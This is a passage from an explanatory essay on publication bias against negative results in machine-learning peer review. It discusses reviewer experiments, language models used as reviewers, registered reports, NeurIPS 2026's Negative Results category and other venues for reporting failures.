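McGreivy and Hakim also used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons in ten articles, and the standard method beat the neural network in seven. The claimed speedup in one article, which had 941 citations by July 2023, fell from up to 1,000 times to 7 times. In another, with 911 citations, the neural network went from 24 times faster than the standard method to 10 times slower. The ten were mostly well-known articles on simpler problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

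Researchers can also avoid a negative result by leaving out the comparison. McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a popular method that experts know to be slower than standard methods on this kind of problem. Only 7 compared its efficiency with a standard method's anywhere in the text, and 5 did so in the abstract. Of the 76 articles that claimed a win, 61 mentioned it in the abstract.

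This contrast overstates the bias somewhat, because articles had to compare speeds to be included in the 76 but not in the 60. Still, 7 in 60 is very few for articles about solving equations that other programs already solve. McGreivy and Hakim also took a broader sample of abstracts, of which 232 mentioned experimental results. Of those, 220 gave only positive results, 12 gave both positive and negative ones, and none gave only negative ones.

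Those counts cover only papers that passed all three filters. McGreivy and Hakim believe that prestigious venues are more likely to accept articles with weak baselines, other things being equal, but they did not examine reviews or rejected manuscripts. They call their findings evidence of reporting bias, not proof. The counts do suggest that reviewers often failed to stop unfair comparisons from being published.

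Reviewers can fail in this way without preferring gains. McGreivy and Hakim say that the machine learning community lacks expertise in numerical methods, and that even specialists find it hard to predict which method will be fastest. Reviewers also miss simpler faults. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a review of 52 experiments on peer review, describes a medical journal that sent 262 reviewers a fake study with 10 major errors. The 203 who returned a review left about two thirds of the errors unmentioned. At another journal, reviewers reported about two of eight planted errors. Boudreau adds that reviewers may notice errors without listing them, and that only 15 of the 203 recommended accepting the fake study.

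### Before the reviewers see anything

In other sciences, many negative results never reach review. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a study by Franco and colleagues of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results (those showing no effect).

There seems to be no such count for machine learning, but *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) describes a habit that would have the same effect. A supervisor asks several students to vary a network by trial and error until one version slightly beats the state of the art, and the team then invents a reason why it works. The paper calls this "grad student descent", after gradient descent, the standard way to train networks. The team does not report the failed versions, so the reader sees a hypothesis that appears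 to have succeeded at the first attempt. This account draws on experience in the field and does not measure how common the habit is.

*Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) separates the submission stage from the review stage in economics, using data on manuscripts as first submitted to a journal. The results already bunched around the threshold for statistical significance more than chance would produce. Reviewers leaned toward significant results in their recommendations, but editors were more likely to reject marginally significant papers before sending them out for review. Overall, peer review changed the distribution of results very little, so most of the distortion in that data was present on submission.

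Authors may submit significant results because they expect reviewers to want them. A survey of manuscripts cannot separate that expectation from the authors' own enthusiasm, so even data this good cannot fully rule out that reviewers contribute to the preference.

### State-of-the-art claims and the ICLR record

The ICML position paper *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) counted how many papers published at major AI conferences mention the state of the art in their abstracts. The share was often above 30 percent between 2021 and 2025.

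The share of accepted papers that claim the state of the art is weak evidence of what reviewers prefer unless the share of submissions making that claim is also known. For example, a conference might accept 2,500 of 10,000 papers, and 750 of the accepted ones might claim the state of the art. If 3,000 submissions made that claim, reviewers accepted 25 percent of them, the same as the rest. If only 1,500 did, reviewers accepted half of them but only about 21 percent of the others. Oh's count covers published papers, so it is consistent with both cases.

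Using ten public leaderboards, which rank models by their average score over many tasks, Oh also tested how solid such claims are. For example, if model A scores 70 on four tasks and 95 on a fifth, while model B scores 71 on the four and 80 on the fifth, A has the higher average, 75 against 72.8. But A loses to B on four of the five tasks and would rank second without the fifth.

For each pair of top models, Oh tested whether the leader's advantage was more than negligible compared with its variation between tasks, whether the leader won on more than 60 percent of tasks, and whether it would still lead if a fifth of the tasks were removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one test. On one well-known language model benchmark, failures were most common among the ten best models, where researchers are most likely to claim the state of the art. Oh studied leaderboards,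 not the results tables in conference papers, but he argues that the same problem affects both. A reviewer who treats a higher average as proof of progress is relying on fairly weak evidence.

ICLR is a good place to study what reviewers reward because it publishes rejected papers too. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than 28,000 submissions from 2017 to 2025. It reports that acceptance was correlated with timely and substantive replies to reviewers, clearer writing, a balanced use of figures, earlier submission and the resolution of disagreements among reviewers. State-of-the-art claims are not among the factors it highlights. The correlation with replies may not be causal, since a strong paper may also be easier to defend.

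*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that a reviewer's overall rating correlates most strongly with the score for contribution, and next with the score for soundness. This could hurt papers about failures, because their soundness is often easier to establish than their contribution. But reviewers may decide on an overall rating first and then choose the other scores to match.

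*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that 71 percent of the papers rejected by ICLR are never published anywhere, although they remain on OpenReview. None of these three analyses compares papers about failures with otherwise similar papers about gains.

### Experiments that change only the result

The cleanest test of reviewers is to randomly assign them versions of a paper that differ only in the result. Mahoney did this in 1977 with a psychology manuscript on whether rewards undermine motivation. Boudreau reports that 67 reviewers returned assessments of five versions with the same introduction and methods. They gave higher scores when the results supported the hypothesis. Mahoney had also planted a contradiction, which about 31 percent of reviewers noticed when the results were positive and about 71 percent noticed when they were negative.

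Boudreau considers the experiment important but imprecise. The 67 reviewers were split among five versions, so each version had only about 13. Reviewers of the same version often disagreed, and some may have preferred the hypothesis to be false.

*Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a notice from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), summarizes a larger experiment from orthopedic surgery. Emerson and colleagues wrote two versions of an invented medical trial, one in which the treatment made a difference and one in which it did not. They randomly assigned 238 reviewers at two journals to one of the versions, and 210 returned a review.

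| Outcome | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Planted errors found, on average | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |

The difference in recommendations may be defensible, since a surgeon may reasonably find it more useful to read about a treatment that works. But usefulness can't explain why the methods scores differed, because the methods sections were identical, or why reviewers found twice as many errors in the no-difference version. Reviewers seem to have read the paper more critically when its result was unwelcome.

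The gap would also grow if three reviewers judged the same paper independently and all had to recommend publication. The positive version would then pass 92 percent of the time and the no-difference version 51 percent. This rule is hypothetical, since editors do not usually require unanimity.

The third experiment is closer to machine learning reviewing because it took place at a conference. Elson, Huff and Utz organized a psychology conference in 2015 and slipped a made-up abstract in with the real submissions, as they report in *Metascience on Peer Review* (2020). Each reviewer saw one of four versions, describing either an original study or a replication, with a result that was or was not statistically significant. The 127 reviewers rated the abstract about one point higher on a ten-point scale when the result was significant, according to *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*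 by Neuroskeptic, a blogger who gave the conference's keynote talk. The evidence was marginal, with a p-value of 0.039, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 4 percent of the time if reviewers had no preference. Reviewers rated replications as highly as original studies.

Elson and colleagues thought the bias was probably too small to affect acceptance rates much at that conference, but a point in the review score may matter more at a conference that rejects three quarters of its papers, because many submissions are close to the acceptance threshold. Neuroskeptic relays two reasons why the finding may not apply elsewhere. The abstracts had at most 300 words, so reviewers had little to judge except the result, which may have exaggerated the effect. The community was also unusually aware of publication bias, which may have reduced the effect. The few similar experiments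 have mostly found larger effects, though studies that found no bias may be harder to publish.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether machine learning reviewers judge a paper differently when it reports a failure rather than a success. The nearest trials concern other influences. One examined whether reviewers mark a paper down when they learn that another conference has rejected it. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the first argument in a discussion has too much influence on the reviewers.

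The medical and psychological evidence makes it plausible that machine learning reviewers prefer gains, but it doesn't show how strongly. Doctors can learn something definite about a treatment from a well-run clinical trial that finds no difference, whereas the failure of a new network is often ambiguous, so some caution toward a paper reporting such a failure may be justified.

### When the reviewer is a language model

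Language models now write some reviews. Lee cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, that 21 percent of 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 were entirely machine-generated. Lee hypothesizes that a model trained mostly on successful papers may be poor at recognizing failure and so may misjudge flawed work. He proposes to test this by comparing reviews a model writes with and without records of failed research.

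Existing experiments on language models as reviewers measure biases other than a preference for gains. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, rewrote papers to sound more or less confident while aiming to preserve the scientific content. The language models favored the confident wording. A critic who carefully lists the limits of a re-test could therefore lose points. But an attack paper can be worded as confidently as any other, so the experiment does not show a bias against reports of failure. In a simulation, *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that language models gave higher scores to papers written by language models than to human papers on the same subject.

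Researchers could easily run the missing experiment on these reviewers because it would need two versions of each paper and no human volunteers. The results would apply only to the models tested.

### What conferences tell reviewers

Conferences' written advice to reviewers and area chairs tends to be more accepting of negative results than the experiments would suggest. Karl and colleagues point out that ICML, like many conferences, asked its reviewers in 2023 to judge novelty, significance and relevance, none of which requires a record score. NeurIPS reminds its area chairs not to expect a record score from a new approach.

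ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for computational linguistics conferences, gives more pointed advice. Its 2022 guidelines, which Rogers and Augenstein wrote, list common objections that count as "lazy thinking". One is that a paper's results are not surprising. Rogers and Augenstein reply that many findings seem obvious in retrospect, but that this does not mean the community already knows them and can build on them. Another objection is that the results are not novel, a broad claim that reviewers must support with references.

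This advice would help people who write critiques, who are often told that everyone already knew their results. NeurIPS, by contrast, gives "well known" results as an example of a reason for the lowest score, so it matters a lot whether its reviewers must show who already knew them.

*LazyReview* (2025) compares the guidelines with practice, using 684 reviews of 476 papers from ACL Rolling Review in 2022. In one of its examples of lazy thinking, a reviewer noted that results with and without transfer learning (reusing what a model learned on one task for another) overlapped, then added, "This is not surprising." The reviewer was dismissing what amounts to a negative result in the way the guidelines warn against. The example shows that not every reviewer follows the guidelines, though it doesn't establish that the objection decided whether the paper was accepted.

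Karl and colleagues want guidelines to include a short section on the value of negative results and what to look for in them. They suggest asking how surprising the failure is, how well the authors explain it and whether the code is public. McGreivy and Hakim propose a simpler rule, that reviewers should treat an unfair comparison as a reason for rejection, but not a failure to beat a baseline. NeurIPS's 2026 guidelines for its "Negative Results" type go further, because they apply to a labeled group of papers.

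### Reviewing a study without its results

Conferences could also hide the results from reviewers. Psychology journals have tested the strongest form of this idea, the registered report. Researchers submit their question and methods before they know the outcome, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers.

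A short calculation shows why 96 percent is suspicious. Let t be the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Suppose a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Then

share of positive results = 0.8t + 0.05(1 − t)

Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80 percent of studies would be positive. To reach 96 percent, researchers would have to run unusually powerful studies, drop failures, or adjust their analyses until something worked. Under the same assumptions, 44 percent positive results would mean that about half the hypotheses were true.

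The 52-point gap is not a measure of reviewer bias, because a registered report removes the authors' temptation to abandon or reshape a failed study as well as the reviewers' temptation to reject it. Researchers also chose the format themselves, and may have chosen it for riskier ideas. Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both explain part of the gap.

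A weaker version hides the results of a finished study. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal et al., 2016) announced a pilot at the journal *BMC Psychology* in which editors and reviewers first judged a manuscript on its rationale and methods alone. This can stop reviewers from favoring successes, but it does nothing about failures that researchers never submit.

Both versions have supporters in machine learning. Gencoglu and colleagues propose that authors submit a hypothesis and an experimental design, that reviewers suggest improvements, and that the authors run the experiments only after acceptance. The paper then appears whatever the results. McGreivy and Hakim also recommend registered reports. Karl and colleagues suggest that reviewers first judge a short version without results and later see the full paper.

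Gencoglu and colleagues say they do not extend their proposal to every paper because there are too few reviewers. NeurIPS, with more than 21,000 submissions a year, could not easily add a round of careful advice on experimental design. Karl and colleagues note that pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plan before running a study, has not caught on in machine learning, despite a NeurIPS workshop on it. They attribute this partly to the speed of the field and to researchers' need to change their plans as they go.

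Reviewers who don't see a paper's results might also unfairly favor familiar ideas that sound likely to work, because someone who proposes an odd new method cannot use its results to overcome their doubts. Karl and colleagues avoid this by showing reviewers the results in the second phase. But a reviewer who dislikes failures could then reject the paper, unless the conference limited the reasons for rejection.

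Hiding results from reviewers would suit some papers about failures better than others. Athalye and colleagues could have described their 2018 re-test in advance, because they examined every eligible defense from one conference and the answer would have mattered whether the defenses held or broke. Qi and colleagues could have done the same for their repeated attacks on durable safeguards. Tramèr and colleagues could not have described their 2020 attacks in advance, because they developed each one by trial and error. In adversarial research, authors also often post their results publicly before a conference reviews them, so a reviewer who follows the field may already know them.

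## The NeurIPS 2026 category for negative results, and other places to publish them

In 2026 NeurIPS chose a simpler remedy than hiding results from reviewers. Authors can now label a main-track paper as a negative result, and the label changes what reviewers should look for. NeurIPS (2026) introduced it as one of five contribution types:

- General, which NeurIPS expects most authors to choose.
- Theory, for papers that mainly contribute analysis and proofs.
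- Use-Inspired, for work that meets a specific need in the real world.
- Concept & Feasibility, for very new ideas that are too broad to validate in a single paper.
- Negative Results, for papers that mainly contribute an understanding of a negative result.

Reviewers fill in the same form for all five types of paper but apply its criteria differently to each. For example, NeurIPS tells them not to penalize a Theory paper for having no experiments and to expect unfamiliar datasets in a Use-Inspired paper.

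Authors choose the type when they submit, and neither they nor the reviewers can change it afterward. NeurIPS also rejects without review any paper submitted to two types or tracks at once, so authors who choose the wrong type can't correct it until the next conference. A reviewer who thinks a General paper is really a negative result must still judge it as a General paper.

### How reviewers should read the criteria

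A Negative Results paper must meet the ordinary standard for quality and also explain its finding. NeurIPS requires a deeper analysis than the observation that an experiment turned out worse than hoped. The analysis can be a rigorous proof, careful experiments guided by a conjecture about the cause, or both. The standard for clarity is the same as for a General paper.

The bar for significance is high. The finding should change how researchers approach an important question, or show that they should approach it differently. A failure that matters to few people does not qualify. A paper doesn't have to offer a way around the problem it reports.

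NeurIPS also sets a high bar for originality, requiring a surprising result that contradicts something many people believe. It gives the example of a proof that a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight line or flat surface, cannot follow a curved boundary. The proof could be rigorous, clear and important but would fail on originality, because readers already know the fact or would not be surprised by it.

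Surprise is hard to judge fairly, because many findings look obvious once explained. Locatello and colleagues described their theorem on disentangled representations as perhaps unsurprising, and ICML still gave them a best-paper award. An author who wrote the same in a Negative Results submission would give reviewers a reason to reject it.

Surprising findings are also more likely to be wrong. Suppose researchers test 100 claims that contradict common belief, and 10 of them are true. If the tests detect a true claim 80 percent of the time and wrongly confirm a false one 5 percent of the time, the researchers will confirm about eight true claims and four or five false ones, so more than a third of their findings will be wrong. If 50 of the claims had been true, only about 6 percent of the findings would be wrong. Reviewers who require surprise therefore need to be stricter about evidence,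 which is a good reason for the demand for deeper analysis.

### The two official examples

NeurIPS names two older papers as models for the category. One is *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017). A risk score estimates the chance that something will happen to a person, such as a new arrest or an illness. Kleinberg and colleagues considered three conditions that a fair score might meet when it covers two groups of people:

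- The score is calibrated in each group, so that about 30 percent of the people who score 0.3 go on to have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but no score can meet all three unless the outcome is equally common in both groups or the score predicts perfectly. The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let p be the share of a group that has the outcome, y the average score of those people, and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to p, so

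p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

which can be rearranged as

x = (1 − y) · p / (1 − p)

If the two groups have different values of p but the same x and y, this can hold for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, meaning that everyone who will have the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

For example, suppose the outcome affects 50 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other, and people who have it score 0.6 on average in both. The formula then gives people without it an average score of 0.4 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. On average, they are rated four times as risky in the first group as in the second, even though the score is calibrated.

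In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that a risk score used in US courts wrongly labeled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The company behind the score replied that it was equally accurate for both groups. The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues showed that both sides could be right and that a better program would not settle the dispute.

The other official example is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). A model generalizes if it does well on data it did not see in training. The two standard explanations for why models generalize were that they are too simple to memorize their training data, and that researchers add regularization, techniques that discourage a model from fitting its data too closely.

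Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The networks learned the labels of all 50,000 training images perfectly, though they did no better than chance on new images. Networks therefore do not need to be too simple to memorize their training data in order to do well on new images. When the researchers kept the true labels and switched off regularization, one network's accuracy on new images fell only from about 89 to 86 percent, so regularization could not be the main explanation for good performance either.

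They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that comes to 103,072 weights, and the networks they tested had over a million.

Both example papers contradicted what many researchers assumed and backed their conclusion with a proof, but neither offered a complete fix. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the usual training procedure might favor simple solutions, though NeurIPS treats that suggestion as secondary to the negative result.

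Neither paper attacks a named defense or method, though, and neither first appeared at NeurIPS. The paper by Zhang and colleagues won a best-paper award at ICLR in 2017. Researchers who want to submit an attack paper under the new label have no official example to follow. The closest case on NeurIPS's list is *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, by Gu and colleagues (2025), which reports negative results from experiments on AI for healthcare. NeurIPS calls it a negative result but assigns it to a separate track for evaluations and datasets because it focuses on experimental evaluation.

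### Three submissions under these rules

A paper that re-tests one published defense and breaks it would probably struggle to get accepted in the Negative Results category. It could meet the quality standard by explaining why the defense failed, for instance by showing that the defense hid its gradient. But unless many people rely on the defense, reviewers could say that few readers need the result. They could also call it unsurprising, because so many defenses have failed since 2018.

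The tools meant to protect artists' pictures are a harder case. Millions of people had downloaded them, and many presumably believed that they worked, so the result mattered and contradicted a popular belief. But the belief was popular among artists, and researchers who had followed the history of adversarial examples may have expected the tools to fail. NeurIPS's example of the linear classifier refers to what "readers" know, which suggests that reviewers should consider what other researchers know rather than what the public knows.

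A paper that breaks many defenses and finds a common cause fits the category much better. The 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients traced seven failures to one fault, which is the kind of analysis NeurIPS wants, and showed designers what to do differently. Reviewers might have marked it down somewhat for originality, because Carlini and Wagner had broken ten detection methods the year before.

The 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, which broke thirteen defenses without finding a common cause, would have had a mixed reception under the new rules. One reviewer complained that most of the attacks used known techniques. That complaint would matter less now, because NeurIPS asks whether the finding is surprising, not whether the tools are new. The same reviewer also said that researchers already expected defenses to fail, and this objection would matter more.

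Under the new rules, a careful null result has a better chance if it is about a popular idea than if it is about a method the researchers invented themselves. When a newly invented method does not beat older ones, the result contradicts no existing belief about it. Karl and colleagues wanted reviewers to accept some papers of this kind, but the new rules exclude nearly all of them. Google DeepMind's finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes went against the hopes of many researchers, but to qualify, the team would probably have needed to do more work on why.

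Researchers reporting a negative result have to show that the effect is absent and not just that they missed it. Suppose they test a popular training trick, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. If they train three networks with the trick and three without, their estimate of its benefit is uncertain by about 1.6 points either way. Finding no difference would not rule out a gain of a full point, which many researchers would consider worth publishing. With 50 networks of each kind, the uncertainty falls to about 0.4 points. NeurIPS asks for careful experimentation but doesn't set a standard for how precise a null result must be, so its reviewers will have to decide case by case.

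### Does the label protect authors or deter them?

NeurIPS says that a Negative Results paper doesn't need a new method or a solution, so reviewers can't fairly make the common objection that it lacks one. If reviewers prefer positive results partly out of habit, as the experiments in medicine and psychology suggest, then labeling the paper in advance could help. The label would also let NeurIPS count these papers for the first time.

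But authors can also report a failure in a General paper, which faces only the ordinary bar and does not need a new method. *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) also encourages in-depth analysis that reveals the limitations of existing methods. Authors therefore have good reason to choose General for a sound attack paper that will surprise few people. They could submit an impossibility proof under Theory, where NeurIPS sets no special bar for significance or originality. NeurIPS itself says that the paper by Kleinberg and colleagues relies heavily on theory.

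The papers that best fit the category need it least. The critiques of disentangled representations and of emergent abilities meet all the criteria, and both won awards before the category existed. Authors with a careful but less surprising result, such as a failed reproduction of a method that most reviewers do not use, need more help. The category makes their papers less likely to be accepted, because it requires a surprising result and a General paper does not have to meet that requirement.

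There is still a reasonable case for the high bar. Ideas can fail in countless ways, and NeurIPS does not have enough reviewers to read about all of them. If ordinary failures qualified, authors could submit any disappointing project as a negative result. NeurIPS is similarly cautious about Concept & Feasibility papers, whose authors also ask reviewers to accept something without the usual evidence.

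The label seems most useful for a paper that overturns a widespread belief without offering a method in its place. Most attack papers and reproductions would be safer as General papers or elsewhere. The label also doesn't provide the formal right of reply for criticized authors, or the link between a critique and the paper it concerns, that the proposers of a refutations track wanted.

### What is known about the first year

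NeurIPS planned to send authors its decisions on 24 September 2026. It does not seem to have published how many authors chose each contribution type or how many papers of each type it accepted. The October newsletter from NeurIPS (2026) gives acceptance figures for tutorials but not for the main track.

The acceptance rate for Negative Results papers would not settle whether the warning about a high bar deters authors, even if NeurIPS released it. A high rate could mean that reviewers welcomed such papers, or that only authors with very strong results submitted. The number of submissions would be more informative, especially in later years, once authors know how the first submissions fared. Once NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, readers should be able to see how reviewers interpreted the requirement that results be surprising.

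No author or reviewer seems to have published an account of how the label worked in practice. *NeurIPS 2026*, an article on the French technology news site FrenchWeb, interprets the contribution types as a sign that a paper's scientific value no longer depends only on a model's raw performance. That may be what NeurIPS intended, but the article is based on the announcement, not on any decisions about papers.

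### Other routes into print

Researchers can also submit a negative result to another NeurIPS track, a journal or a workshop. These differ in what reviewers require and in the credit authors receive.

| Route | What a paper about a failure must show | Where it is published | Presentation at NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main track, Negative Results | Deep analysis of an important and surprising failure | NeurIPS proceedings | With the main track |
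| Evaluations and Datasets track | Rigorous evidence and insight into evaluation or data | NeurIPS proceedings | Alongside the main track |
| Reproducibility track | A sound study of whether published claims hold | TMLR | In Sydney only |
| TMLR and the Journal Track | Claims that the evidence supports, of interest to some readers | TMLR | If chosen, alongside the main track |
| Workshop | Depends on the workshop | Usually no formal proceedings | At the workshop |

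The Evaluations and Datasets track is the most promising alternative for many critiques. It has its own review form and eight contribution types, and NeurIPS (2026) mentions negative results under two of them. One type covers replications, audits and stress tests of existing evaluations. Reviewers of these papers should ask whether a negative result is "deep and carefully controlled". The other covers empirical studies of data, including "negative or critical empirical results". NeurIPS does not require surprising results or set a higher bar for either type, and says that exposing a failure can be as original as inventing a method.

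Reviewers in this track should also treat the contribution type as a guide, not a rigid label, so choosing the wrong type hurts a paper less than in the main track. Like ACL Rolling Review, NeurIPS tells reviewers to provide references if they argue that a paper lacks novelty.

A paper has to teach readers something about evaluation or data, not just about a method. The critique of min-p would fit easily because it concerned human ratings, benchmarks and unequal tuning, but a proof that a type of defense cannot work would not. Accepted papers appear at NeurIPS itself, though under the name of a different track.

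NeurIPS added its reproducibility track in 2026 by adopting the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started at ICLR in 2018 as an experiment in which researchers picked a paper and tried to reproduce its results. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) says that the usual emphasis on novelty does not easily reward such work, because a reproduction offers no new architecture, record score or dataset. It also says that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation.

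To enter this track, authors must first get their study accepted by TMLR. A committee then checks only whether the paper suits the program. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) requires the study to concern papers published in 2025 or later. That would include the min-p paper and TAR, the safeguard for open-weight models, both published at ICLR 2025. It would exclude "Privacy for Free", from 2022, and the misused KL divergence formula from 2020. Authors therefore can't use the track to correct older errors, which may have done the most damage because more people have had time to build on them.

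The two announcements also differ on timing. The call requires TMLR to have accepted the study between 20 June 2025 and 30 September 2026, while the blog post requires authors to have submitted it between those dates. A study submitted in May 2025 and accepted that August would qualify under the call but not under the blog post.

The new track gives researchers visibility but no additional publication. They present their existing TMLR paper in Sydney, one of the three cities hosting the conference. The paper does not enter the NeurIPS proceedings, and they may not present it in any other NeurIPS track.

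TMLR considers papers about failures of any age. Its reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the paper's claims and whether at least some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings. They do not require novelty or a record score. A paper showing that one little-used defense is weak can pass both tests if it claims no more than it shows. Reviewers can still use the question about readers to dismiss a reproduction they find boring. Andreas Kirsch reportedly had this difficulty with his.

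A TMLR paper can reach NeurIPS through the Journal Track, which presents papers that journals have already accepted. NeurIPS (2026) chose 88 papers, 64 of them from TMLR. That is very few compared with the thousands that the main track accepts each year, so most TMLR authors cannot count on being chosen. Only two of the 64 titles mention limitations, one of a class of sequence models and the other of a kind of network modeled on biological neurons. Titles are a poor guide to findings, but the list does not suggest that the track regularly presents negative results.

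NeurIPS calls TMLR a high-prestige journal, though as a partner it has an interest in saying so. Its account of the reproducibility challenge suggests that publication in TMLR was not enough incentive on its own for researchers to do this work. The organizers moved the challenge's papers to TMLR in 2023, held a separate conference at Princeton in 2025 and joined NeurIPS in 2026, and they say each step was meant to strengthen that incentive.

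Workshops are the easiest place to report a failure. The best-known series for this is "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which began at NeurIPS in 2020 and invites papers on ideas that should have worked but didn't. As NeurIPS now does, it asks authors to investigate why the idea failed, but the failure doesn't have to overturn a popular belief. Some of its papers have appeared in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, which is unusual for a workshop. Its organizers have to compete for a place at each conference, and NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for 2026.

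BlackboxNLP (2026), a workshop on how language-processing networks work, is running a reproducibility challenge on recent papers in its field. Participants can test whether a paper's baselines were strong enough, including by comparison with random or trivial methods, and whether its findings hold for other datasets and languages.

A workshop paper earns less credit than a conference or journal paper, but it rarely has a downside for authors. NeurIPS allows them to submit work they have already presented at a workshop without formal proceedings. The studies of unlearning and of artists' tools both first appeared at workshops.
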